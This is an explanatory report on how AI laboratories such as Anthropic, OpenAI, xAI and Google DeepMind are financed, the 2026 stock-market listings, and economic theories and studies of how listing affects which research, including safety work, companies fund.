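# Financial incentives and research agendas in commercially funded AI laboratories

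## How AI laboratories are financed and what a stock-market listing changes

An AI laboratory is a company, or part of one, that trains large general-purpose AI models and does research on them. The best known are Google DeepMind, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude). Running such a laboratory costs billions of dollars a year, much of it for compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run models. Some of the money pays for work that will never be sold, such as proofs in pure mathematics.

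Investors may or may not value such work, and in 2026 the mix of investors changed. Anthropic held an initial public offering (IPO), or listing, which is the first sale of a company's shares to the general public, after which they trade on a stock exchange. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the laboratory xAI, also held one. OpenAI prepared for an IPO and then postponed it.

### Parent companies, private investors and public shareholders

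Google owns and funds Google DeepMind, mostly with revenue from advertising. The laboratory's leaders get their budget from Google's executives rather than from investors. Google's shares have traded publicly since 2004, so DeepMind also has public shareholders, though indirectly. Even a very profitable parent company can want outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* noted in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out.

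OpenAI depends on private investors, and it needs more money than the venture capital funds that normally back startups can supply. In Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026), Jay Ritter, who directs the IPO Initiative at the University of Florida, listed big technology firms, sovereign wealth funds and mutual funds among its backers. The company raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. In November it raised another $15 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to a CNBC report cited in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. It had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. A private company avoids constant public reporting, but if it spends more than it earns, it needs another funding round, which its investors can decline.

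The main thing private shareholders lack is liquidity, the ability to turn their shares into cash. This matters a good deal to staff at AI laboratories because they are paid partly in shares. These shares vest, or become the employee's own, on a schedule that usually runs over several years. Even vested shares are hard to sell while the company is private. The usual remedy is a tender offer, an arranged sale in which investors buy shares from employees. The company decides when to hold one, and generally who may sell and how much. Once the company has listed and its temporary limits on insider sales have run out, employees can sell vested shares through a broker without waiting for the company to arrange a sale.

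Public shareholders now own part of Anthropic and part of xAI's parent, SpaceX. Elon Musk merged xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, into SpaceX in February 2026, in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). xAI is therefore one part of a larger listed company, much as DeepMind is. Anthropic sells only AI, so its share price reflects investors' view of the laboratory itself.

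These arrangements overlap. Google and Amazon will be among the largest shareholders of the newly listed Anthropic, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). Anthropic probably listed because it has promised to spend some $900 billion on computing infrastructure over the years to 2045, and because a listed company can borrow more easily. Private money had not run out. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports from the company's accounts that by the end of June it had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments.

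Anthropic is unusual among listed companies because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. Axios quoted that benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Few such companies have ever listed, and those that have are much smaller, as the Associated Press pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. The directors' duty doesn't set how much the company must spend on safety or science, and nobody has yet seen how it holds up under pressure from shareholders at this scale.

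### The steps of a listing

A US listing starts with a draft filing. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Form S-1 contains the prospectus, which sets out the company's accounts, risks and ownership. At this stage only the SEC's staff and the company's advisers read the draft. The staff may ask for clearer accounting, evidence for business claims or a fuller account of the risks, and the company revises the draft in response. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) counted five confidential amendments. The company raises no money at this stage and can still decide not to list. The review gives the regulator information and some influence over what investors will later read.

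Then the prospectus becomes public, as Anthropic's did on 26 October, and investors, journalists, rivals and the company's own employees can all read it on the same day. Anthropic's showed that a first-half net loss of $80.7 billion came largely from a fair-value charge, a non-cash loss that a company records when securities it has issued become more valuable. Some figures were still blank, including third-quarter revenue and the whole table of contractual commitments. An amendment on 2 November filled both gaps and reported a third-quarter operating loss (operating costs minus revenue, before financing effects) of $567 million.

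Executives then hold a roadshow, a series of meetings in which they present the company to large investors and take their questions. A company that filed confidentially must make its prospectus public some time before the roadshow, and FutureSearch's *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?* (2026) put the earliest start for Anthropic's at 10 November. Some investors learn financial details sooner, and a fairly small group of them can change a company's expected value before the public can buy shares. Reuters reported, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026), that current and prospective investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some financial details at an investor event.

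A company prices its shares after the SEC has declared its registration effective. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reported that Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November it set the price at $83 and the number at 980 million, for a total of $81.3 billion. Most of the money went to the company, which sold about 956 million of the shares for $79.4 billion, while existing holders sold the other 24 million or so for about $2 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026). A private placement led by suppliers such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google raised a further $26 billion for non-voting shares. The banks shared about $550 million in fees.

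A company and its banks also choose its first public shareholders at this point. An analyst quoted in The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) estimated that orders for Anthropic's shares reached about six times the number available. Around half of the institutional accounts that asked for shares got none, The Irish Times reported, and individual investors got 15 per cent.

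Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. The first trade in a new listing comes after the opening bell because the exchange and the lead banks first gather buy and sell orders, which can take hours for a large listing, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. The company received none of the gain over the offering price. At the closing price, the shares it sold in the offering would have raised about $13.6 billion more. From that day, anyone, including employees, could look up what the company was worth.

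Most insiders cannot sell immediately after a listing because they have agreed to a waiting period, called a lock-up. But Anthropic's lock-up allows substantial early sales. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, a group made up mainly of current and former employees and of officers other than the founders could sell up to 316 million shares on the first trading day, and the total rises to about 1.6 billion by the 76th day. (These are ceilings, and they date from before Anthropic enlarged the offering.) Existing holders sold only 24 million shares in the offering itself, so insiders get their liquidity mainly from the lock-up releases. Larger releases follow the company's results, with up to 1.7 billion shares after the annual figures and up to 3 billion after those for the first quarter of 2027 or on the 180th day, whichever comes first. The seven founders must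 wait for the third-quarter results of 2027 or for a year, whichever comes first, though they may transfer up to 29 per cent of their holdings after about six months.

Once listed, companies must currently file accounts every quarter. In May, the SEC (2026) proposed letting them choose half-yearly reports instead. The law firm A&O Shearman expected final rules from the SEC's wider reform programme in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026). Shareholders can regularly see what the company spends and sell their shares if they dislike it. Their votes count for less at Anthropic, where the founders jointly hold a special share with just over half the votes on ordinary matters.

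### The quiet period

For much of this time the law also limits what a company may say. Lawyers call this the quiet period, a term the securities laws do not define, according to the SEC's explainer, *Quiet Period*. The restrictions come from Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933, and Securities Lawyer 101 (2026) divides the process into three stages. Before the public filing, a company may not offer its shares to the public. Between the filing and the SEC's approval, it may make oral offers, but written offers must be made through a prospectus that meets the SEC's requirements. It may complete sales only after approval.

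Whether a statement breaks these rules depends on whether it counts as an "offer", a word regulators read very broadly. Optimistic remarks about how fast a company or its industry is growing can count, because regulators think they predispose investors to buy before the vetted facts are out. Lawyers call breaking these rules gun-jumping. Companies may still release factual business information and brief notices of a planned offering with limited details, which is why Anthropic's announcement of 1 June gave no price or number of shares.

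The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) dates the middle window from the first *public* filing. On that reading, Anthropic was in the strictest window until 26 October, and OpenAI is still in it if it intends to list. Announcing research poses a difficulty for laboratories that a shoe manufacturer doesn't face. A research paper looks like factual information, but a post announcing that the same result puts the company's models far ahead of its competitors' looks much more like selling.

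### The listings of 2026

SpaceX listed on 12 June, before Anthropic. WAMC's *SpaceX stock skyrockets on high demand on first day of trading* (2026) gives SpaceX's share prices, and Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* compares the two offerings. The banks had an option to buy extra shares in both offerings.

| | SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First trade | 12 June 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
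| Offer price | $135 | $83 |
| Close on the first day | $160.95 | $97.17 |
| Raised in the offering | about $75 billion | $81.3 billion |
| With the banks' extra shares | $86 billion | about $93.5 billion if they take them all |
| Value at the first close | about $2.1 trillion | about $1.75 trillion fully diluted |

A "fully diluted" valuation includes shares that do not exist yet but probably will, such as those issued when employees exercise stock options. The National put Anthropic's value at about $1.27 trillion, counting only shares already outstanding. Both the diluted and undiluted figures are in use, and readers can easily mistake the difference for a disagreement.

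OpenAI announced its own confidential filing on 8 June in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), which left the timing of a listing open. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing work on safety.

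### What the money pays for

Most research at these companies improves products. It brings in revenue by making models more capable, cheaper to run or better at something customers pay for, such as writing software. Competition pushes laboratories toward this work whether or not they are about to go public. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI shut down or delayed several projects and concentrated on its coding agent, Codex, while Anthropic's rival product was pulling ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future*.

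Safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. It includes alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intended, and interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named both as continuing investments in his listing-day message, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Some of this work helps sales, since businesses want a model that follows instructions, but research on whether a future system might escape human control has a less obvious customer.

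A science programme is research in a field such as mathematics or biology that a company funds even though it yields no product to sell. In biology, the line between a science programme and product research is blurry. *Anthropic Prices IPO At $83 Per Share* (dpa-AFX, 2026) mentions that Anthropic has research partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines, including Bristol Myers Squibb. If Claude proves useful in that work, the drug companies are obvious customers, which makes the work close to product research. A theorem has no such buyer, though it may help the company's reputation. It is therefore more useful to classify research by who would pay for the result than by its scientific field.

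### When a listing could change research

A planned stock-market listing can affect a laboratory before it takes place. Executives who expect to defend their spending to shareholders next year may trim it now, and employees who expect to sell their shares may stay in jobs they would otherwise leave. During the listing process, rules on public statements can change what a laboratory says without changing what it studies. Afterwards, shareholders can press for profits, and employees who have sold shares can afford to leave.

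Anthropic's shares have traded only since 19 November, so nearly everything on record about its research comes from the months before, when it expected a listing and its speech was restricted. OpenAI, which expects a listing but has not had one, and Google DeepMind, whose parent listed long ago, offer partial comparisons. Neither is a clean control, because the same months also brought intense competition, very large sums of new money and public alarm about AI safety, any of which could shift a research budget. The causal question is therefore whether the same laboratory, with the same money and rivals, would have studied different things or spoken differently if it had neither listed nor expected to list.

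## Economic theory of company-funded research and stock-market pressure

Economists have studied company-funded research since the late 1950s, and most start from the view that companies will do too little of it. The worry is greatest for basic research, which aims at understanding rather than at making a product. Richard Nelson, in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), argued that basic research makes later inventions possible, but that nobody can predict which ones. A company with a narrow range of products can use only a few of these inventions, so Nelson expected diversified companies to fund the most basic research. A profit-seeking company also stops increasing its research spending when another dollar would bring back only a dollar. If outsiders benefit too, the country as a whole would gain from more spending. In a later essay, *Reflections on "The Simple Economics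 of Basic Research"*, Nelson stood by most of the argument but corrected one point by noting that companies can sometimes patent the results of basic research.

Arrow (1962) argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that companies underinvest in research because it is risky, because they capture only part of its value, and because one discovery can serve any number of users at no extra cost.

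Shareholders can spread the risk of research by owning small parts of many companies. But then the managers who choose the projects don't bear the full consequences, and insuring a project against failure would weaken their incentive to make it succeed. Arrow's partial remedy was a large corporation that in effect insures itself by running many projects, each small relative to its revenue. Google fits that description better than Anthropic or OpenAI does.

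Economists use "appropriability" to mean the share of a discovery's value that the company paying for the research captures. Arrow thought this share was low. A buyer can't judge a piece of information before having it, and after having it no longer needs to pay. Using a discovery reveals at least part of it to competitors, and employees who change jobs take knowledge with them. Patents give only limited protection. Arrow gave the example of a metal that turns out to resist heat. The discoverer might charge people who use the metal for that purpose, but could hardly charge a chemist who hears of the result and tests related metals. Nearly all the value of basic research comes from this kind of further research.

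Letting one more person use a discovery costs nothing, so it should be free, but then nobody earns anything by making it. Arrow concluded that governments, universities or other bodies that don't depend on profit would have to pay for much of this research.

### Why companies fund it anyway

Companies do fund some basic research, however. In *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, first published in 1990, Rosenberg (2009) wrote that the US federal government still paid for about two-thirds of American basic research, and asked why companies paid for any.

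AcaWiki's summary of the article lists several answers. Established companies can plan far enough ahead to wait for the returns, and some venture investors accept a low chance of success for a large payoff. People working on an applied problem sometimes discover something fundamental by accident, and researchers' own interests can also lead them to basic research. A company may also need to contribute to a research community to learn what its members know. Finally, research can show buyers that a company is competent. Rosenberg confined this last point to unusual markets, such as those where the government is the only buyer, but it may extend to AI, where few customers can judge a model's reasoning for themselves.

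*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines its title term as a company's ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge. This ability comes largely from existing knowledge of related subjects, which a company builds partly by doing its own research. A company with this ability can exploit new science early, or catch up quickly if a competitor makes a major advance.

This complicates Arrow's argument about appropriability. If knowledge leaks easily, a company gains less from its own discoveries but can use more of other people's, provided it has the expertise. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, showed that leakage can therefore raise an industry's total research spending. This is most likely where learning is hard and where one company's progress does little damage to another's profits, though the second condition does not describe AI laboratories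 well.

To test the idea, Cohen and Levinthal used data on 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturers in the mid-1970s. They compared research spending, as a percentage of sales, with research managers' ratings of how much each science mattered to their industry. Spending rose with the importance of basic sciences (a coefficient of 0.189) and fell slightly with that of applied sciences (−0.080). They had expected this gap because university researchers don't produce basic science with any one company's needs in mind, which makes it harder to absorb. Computer science looked more like a basic science, which they attributed to how fast the field was moving. In chemicals and electrical equipment, spending seemed to rise with leakage, though the result was weaker under one of their statistical methods. The evidence is indirect because they could not measure how hard the learning was. Their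 spending figures also cover all research and development, so they inferred their explanation of *basic* research from their model.

Absorptive capacity is a good reason for an AI laboratory to study machine learning theory or what happens inside models, but a weaker reason to study number theory. Employing number theorists helps the company understand and use outside research in number theory, which doesn't help it build models unless the mathematics is useful for training or testing them.

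### A funding condition

All these considerations fit into one inequality. A company that looks only to its own interest funds a project if

aV + T + H + P > C

V is the total value of the discovery to everyone, and a is the share of it that the company captures. T is the improvement to the company's own models, including any that comes from outside knowledge its staff learn to use. H is the gain in hiring and keeping researchers. P is the gain in reputation or share price not accounted for by the other terms. C is the cost, including displaced compute (what the company would have earned by using the same chips for something else). Every term is an expected value in today's money, so V allows for the chance that the project fails. Arrow's argument is that a is close to zero for basic research.

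Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory is considering a mathematics programme. The results would be worth $500 million to the world, and the company would capture 2 per cent of that, or $10 million. The company would also gain $25 million from better models, $20 million from easier hiring and $15 million from its improved reputation. Salaries would cost $20 million and displaced compute $40 million. The benefits total $70 million and the costs $60 million, so the programme goes ahead, though on captured value alone it would lose $50 million. If the company's benefits fell by more than $10 million, it would drop the programme, even though the results would be worth more than eight times what the programme costs.

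A listing could change that decision in either direction:

| $ million (invented) | Before a listing | After, if investors watch earnings | After, if investors reward headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured value, aV | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Better models, T | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Hiring, H | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Reputation and share price, P | 15 | −5 | 40 |
| Total benefit | 70 | 45 | 95 |
| Cost, C | 60 | 60 | 60 |
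| Decision | Fund | Drop | Fund, perhaps expand |

P is the term most directly exposed, and it can turn negative if investors regard the programme as waste. H could go either way. A company with easily sold shares can attract people without also offering them scientific freedom, which lowers H. But researchers who are already rich may care more about interesting work, which raises it. A listing does little to V. It might raise a, if shareholders press the company to keep results secret or to sell them. C could fall, because the money raised buys more chips, or rise, if customers are waiting for compute and every hour spent on mathematics visibly costs revenue. (The table leaves C alone for simplicity.)

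A higher share price helps a company if it sells new shares, pays staff in shares or uses shares to buy other companies, though the higher price doesn't itself bring in cash. Managers who are about to sell their own shares get more income from a higher price, so they may give P more weight than the company should.

### Stein's model of short-termism

Short-termism means giving up long-run value to improve results that investors can see now. The traditional objection is that investors aren't fools. If they see through inflated earnings, managers gain nothing by inflating them. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that this doesn't follow. The model works like this:

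1. A company's earnings have a lasting part and a passing part. Investors see only the total, and use it to forecast future earnings and set the share price.
2. Managers can raise this year's earnings by an amount b if they skip some investments. This costs c(b) next year. They first skip projects that barely earn the required return r, then better and better ones, so each extra dollar costs more than the last.
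3. Investors can't see b.
4. Managers care about today's share price because they will sell a fraction π of their shares at that price.
5. Investors understand all this. They work out how much managers will inflate earnings and subtract that amount before making a forecast.
6. Managers inflate earnings anyway. Investors will subtract the expected amount whatever managers do, so a manager who made every worthwhile investment would report lower earnings and run what looked like a weaker company.

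Both sides would do better if managers didn't cut and investors didn't expect them to. But if investors expected no cuts, managers could fool them by cutting, so the arrangement wouldn't last. Stein compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each act sensibly and both end up worse off.

Managers keep cutting until

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα₀/r)

The left side is next year's cost of one more dollar of earnings today. α₀, on the right side, measures how strongly investors revise their forecasts of future earnings in response to this year's figure. If managers sell no shares (π = 0), the right side is 1 + r and they make every worthwhile investment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that r is 10 per cent, π is 10 per cent and α₀ is 0.5. The right side is then about 1.83, so managers will give up as much as $1.83 next year for $1 now, as if new investments had to return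 83 per cent instead of 10. If α₀ is only 0.1, the required return falls to 34 per cent.

Young companies should therefore feel less pressure, because their current earnings are a poor predictor of their future. Stein quoted a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Anthropic had not reached that point when it listed, as it had an operating loss in the third quarter.

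Stein read π broadly, to include the chance of a takeover and the need to sell new shares. Anthropic's large cash reserves reduce that need, and its founders hold just over half the votes, so they have little reason to fear a hostile bid. The remaining source of pressure is share sales by managers and staff, which the early lock-up releases allow. On balance, the pressure Stein described looks weak for Anthropic at first and likely to grow.

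Companies under stock-market pressure cut investments that outsiders can't distinguish from ordinary running costs. Stein's examples include extra attention to clients and low prices to win market share. A new factory is safe from these cuts because outsiders can see it. Research is partly visible, since company accounts report the total spent but not what each project gets. An AI company could move people from interpretability to coding products without changing its reported research budget.

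Stein also considered companies that combine a young research unit with a mature business, as Google does with DeepMind. The mature business supplies cash, so the company has less need to please investors. But investors also read the mature business's earnings closely, and managers may take money from the research unit to improve them. Stein called the case of Analog Devices, a listed chip maker that financed outside start-ups, suggestive. The start-ups' losses stayed out of its income statement until 1985, when accounting rules changed. Its investment in them fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research kept growing.

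Stein's model faces serious objections. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* starts from the point that shareholders needn't wait for a good investment to pay off, because the share price rises at once and even the most impatient trader gains. This is true of investments that traders can see and evaluate, but Stein's model concerns those they can't. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that pressure from investors is healthy because it stops managers from spending shareholders' money on projects they merely like. Investors could easily suspect an AI laboratory's science programme of being such a project, and Stein's model can't rule that out. Jensen also pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments. Stein replied that this is what one would expect if managers were too cautious, because they would then approve only very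 good projects.

### When investors reward visible achievements

Investors may judge a company by something other than earnings, and managers then have a reason to produce too much of it. Aghion and Stein (2008), in *Growth versus Margins*, modelled a manager who divides effort between increasing sales and improving profit margins. Investors see the results but not the effort, and use the results to judge the manager's ability. Ability shows most clearly in whatever the manager is working hardest at. So if investors believe a company is pursuing sales growth, they pay most attention to sales growth, which gives the manager a reason to keep pursuing it.

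A company can concentrate on growth for too long because slower growth would disappoint investors, even when it has won most of its potential customers and ought to be cutting costs. When the manager does change course, the change is late and too abrupt. Aghion and Stein's example is Amazon. Until about the end of 1999, analysts valued it almost entirely on growth, and the company concentrated on growth. Analysts then turned to costs, and the company did the same for nearly two years.

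Aghion and Stein's logic could also apply to research, which they didn't model, if investors treat a famous proof as evidence of how good a company's models are. In the table above, P rises from $15 million to $40 million. Take a second invented project with no captured value, $5 million of model improvement, $10 million in hiring and a cost of $50 million. With a P of $40 million it passes, although its other benefits total only $15 million. Investors may be right to be impressed, since a laboratory with weak models couldn't produce the proof. The trouble starts when they come to expect regular breakthroughs, because a quarter without one then counts as bad news and managers will spend a lot to avoid it.

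Research spending that is excessive for the company may still be good for everyone else. If companies normally underfund basic research, as Arrow argued, then investors' taste for headlines makes up some of the shortfall. But it helps only with problems that are already famous, and the support could vanish quickly if investors turned their attention to profit margins, as they did with Amazon.

### Private ownership for new ideas, public ownership for known ones

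*Incentives to Innovate and the Decision to Go Public or Private* (Ferreira, Manso and Silva, 2014) examines how ownership affects a company's choice between a conventional project and an innovative one. In the model, public and private companies differ mainly in what outsiders can see. Everyone sees a public company's first-year result, but only insiders and well-informed investors see a private company's. Outsiders cannot see which project a public company chose.

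In an example with invented numbers, a success pays 1 and a failure pays 0. The conventional project succeeds half the time in each of two years, so it is worth 1.00. The innovative project has a 40 per cent chance of success in the first year. If it succeeds, its chance in the second year is 90 per cent, and if it fails, the company returns to the conventional project. The innovative project is therefore worth 0.4 × 1.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.06, so the company should innovate.

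If the company is public and investors trust it to innovate, they will value it at 1.9 after a successful first year. An insider can exploit this by secretly choosing the conventional project, which succeeds more often, and selling at 1.9 if it does. That is worth 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.20, which is more than 1.06. Investors anticipate this and pay less, so an honest innovator who has to sell early gets too little. In this example, the company never innovates if the insider has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of having to sell early with no informed buyer available.

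In a private company, an insider whose project has failed can sell shares to outsiders who don't know about the failure. These buyers can't tell whether the seller has bad news or just needs cash, so they pay more than the shares are worth. The insider therefore loses less from failure and becomes more willing to try innovative projects, which fail more often than conventional ones. Ferreira and colleagues call this tolerance for failure. It can go too far, leading a private company to choose an innovative project worth less than the conventional one. They conclude that, if both forms of ownership cost the same to finance, a company should be private while it explores new ideas and public while it exploits known ones.

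Applying this theory to AI laboratories takes some care. Large private laboratories are less opaque than the private companies in the model. Anthropic's investors, for example, cut their valuations before its listing because they had heard financial details. The model also concerns innovations that pay the company if they succeed, whereas a company may prove a theorem and earn almost nothing from it. And using an existing AI model to attack an old mathematical problem might count as exploiting a known idea. The theory applies better to choices such as whether to improve today's kind of AI model or look for a different kind.

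### Tsoy's model of safety investment

None of this deals specifically with safety research. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several competing businesses that build on it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Safety in this paper means avoiding fairly ordinary errors, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking.

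The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each business then bargains with it over the fee, decides how much safety training to add for its own use, and finally decides how much to sell. More training data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. In the basic version, accidents harm only the businesses, through lost reputation or fines, but the provider still has a reason to invest in safety because its customers will pay more for a safer model.

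Tsoy found that the businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. Having fewer accidents lowers a business's costs and helps it take sales from its rivals, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from this shift in sales. The provider, however, may spend too little. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring rivalry, that a safety improvement would cost $30 million and be worth $10 million to each of five businesses. A provider that can bargain for half of the $50 million gain collects $25 million, so it doesn't make the improvement. The five businesses would be willing to cover the $5 million shortfall together, but each negotiates separately. In the funding condition, this corresponds to a low *a*, caused by limited bargaining power rather than leaks.

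Competition between the businesses gives each of them a reason to outdo the others on safety, but it also reduces the profits that pay for safety, so total investment in it can fall. In the model, a legal minimum for safety never lowers investment, but if it is too strict, the provider may leave the market or the businesses may stop using AI.

The result rests on restrictive assumptions: there is one provider, all the businesses are alike, access to AI doesn't drive any of them out of the market, and extra safety training doesn't make the AI less useful. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks, so the result doesn't cover research on whether a future system might escape human control. Tsoy's model has no shareholders. A provider with perfectly patient owners would still underinvest, so finding little safety research after a stock-market listing wouldn't by itself show that the listing was the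 cause.

### Rival predictions

The theories give different predictions about which research will change and when. Some of the predictions below extend the models to AI laboratories, which most of them were not developed to describe.

| Explanation | What should change | When |
|---|---|---|
| Low appropriability (Arrow) | Unprofitable research stays scarce under any ownership | When patents, secrecy or the chance to sell results change |
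| Learning from outside (Cohen and Levinthal) | Research close to the company's own technology survives | When the outside field speeds up or slows down |
| Pressure on earnings (Stein) | Research that investors can't see shrinks | Before share sales, and more as profits approach |
| Reward for headlines (Aghion and Stein) | Famous problems get more money, then abruptly less | Before share sales, then when investors turn to margins |
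| Visible results (Ferreira and colleagues) | Risky new approaches give way to known ones | When outsiders begin to see regular results |
| Bargaining over fees (Tsoy) | Safety work follows what customers will pay for | When fees, fines or bargaining power change |

A laboratory's total research budget reveals little about which theory is right. Statistical studies of companies that went public can show whether innovation falls after a listing, but several of these theories would explain a fall. Comparing little-known and famous projects within one laboratory is more useful. If the little-known projects shrink while the famous ones grow, investors' attention is a likely cause. If both shrink when chips are short and recover when new data centres open, a shortage of computing power is the more likely cause. If both shrink only after the company starts to report a profit, that favours Stein's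 theory, unless the projects were poor, in which case it favours Jensen's. Telling those two theories apart would require knowing what the cancelled projects would have found.

Stein warned that company accounts are poor evidence of short-termism, since managers would cut what the accounts don't show separately. Monthly records of which teams got staff and chips would be much better evidence than reported research spending.

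## Statistical studies of companies that went public

Companies rarely publish detailed records of their research, so economists have relied on patents, reported research spending, spending on buildings and equipment, and surveys of executives. The results are mixed. Going public seems to lower the quality of what a company invents in-house, and some executives cut research to please investors. But going public can also raise money for research that a company couldn't otherwise afford.

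### Completed and withdrawn listings

Comparing a company before and after its listing is misleading, because companies choose when to list. Many list soon after a success, when they have something to show investors, and the years after a success are likely to look worse whatever the company does. Profits, for example, tend to fall after a listing, but they fall in much the same way at companies that filed for a listing and then withdrew, so the listing is probably not the cause.

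Bernstein (2011), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that completed an IPO in the United States with companies that filed for one but withdrew and stayed private. The filings date from 1985 to 2003. Roughly 1,500 of the companies went public and just over 300 withdrew, and all of them had patents. The *Journal of Finance* published the final version in 2015.

A company may, however, withdraw because its technology has disappointed, and its later patents would then be worse for reasons unrelated to staying private. Bernstein needed something that affected whether companies listed but not how good they were, and used changes in the NASDAQ index. After a company files, its banks collect orders from investors. If the index falls during this time, investors offer less and more companies withdraw. No single applicant causes the fall, and a few bad weeks on the market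 are unlikely to affect what a company's researchers invent three years later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 companies file just before the market falls and 100 similar companies file just before it rises. In the first group 70 complete their listing, and in the second 90 do. Some years later, the first group's patents have an average quality score of 100 and the second group's have 92. The calculation is

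effect of listing = (92 − 100) / (0.90 − 0.70) = −40

The groups differ by 8 points, but the market changed whether a company listed for only a fifth of the companies. If listing explains the whole gap, it must have caused an average drop of 40 points in those companies. Statisticians call the market movement an instrumental variable. The method compares all the companies that filed in a bad month with all those that filed in a good one, so the result isn't biased by weak companies withdrawing more often, as long as both groups started with the same share of them.

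Bernstein's estimate can't be read as causal if the market affects invention other than through whether a company lists. For instance, a slump could make it harder for private companies to raise money for research. That would make the companies that stayed private look less inventive, so the estimate would understate the damage from listing. If a boom encouraged newly listed companies to rush out minor inventions, the estimate would overstate the damage.

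Bernstein measured the quality of a company's own inventions mainly by how often later patents cite its patents. The estimated fall in quality after a listing, relative to companies that stayed private, was 50 per cent in the 2011 draft and about 40 per cent in the published version. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. Newly listed companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside.

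So listed companies do less of their best work themselves and buy more of it, which doesn't necessarily mean they innovate less overall. Ferreira, Manso and Silva's theory, in which private companies explore new ideas and public ones exploit existing ones, would predict something like this. The short-termism Stein described could also produce it. A third explanation is that inventors may have left because they could suddenly sell their shares and afford to go. Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie later used Bernstein's method to study employees after a listing.

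The method's main weakness is that it measures the effect only on companies whose decision to list depended on the market, not those that would have listed in any conditions. The period also includes the dot-com boom, when many unusual companies listed.

*VC & the Decline of IPOs* (2026) provides evidence on the comparison group. It examines returns on companies that filed to list, with and without venture capital (VC) backing. Among those that withdrew, 27.8 per cent of the venture-backed companies had a positive risk-adjusted return, against 12.5 per cent of the others. Among those that listed, the shares were almost equal (22.6 and 22.3 per cent). Some venture-backed companies may therefore withdraw because they have good alternatives, rather than because they are weak. This doesn't overturn Bernstein's result, since such companies should be spread evenly between good and bad months by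 chance. But it affects how the result should be interpreted, because for some of these companies the alternative to listing was to stay private with capable backers, which may be an unusually good setting for research.

The shift appears in the innovations companies introduce as well as in their patents. *Going Public* (Wies and Moorman, 2015) found that companies introduced more innovations, and a greater variety of them, after listing, but that these were less risky and fewer were breakthroughs. If AI laboratories follow the same pattern, their number of releases would rise while the research behind them became more cautious.

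### Executives and earnings targets

Patent records don't show why managers change course. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked managers directly in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveying 401 financial executives and interviewing another 20. Most of their analysis uses the 312 respondents they could identify as working for public companies.

Of the executives surveyed, 78 per cent would give up some economic value in exchange for smoother earnings. Graham and colleagues also found that 55 per cent would avoid starting a very valuable project if it meant missing the earnings that analysts expected that quarter. The most relevant figure is higher still. According to Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, the survey found that 80 per cent would cut discretionary spending on research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings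 target. (They also cite the 78 per cent as the share who would sacrifice long-term value to meet targets, but that question was about smooth earnings.)

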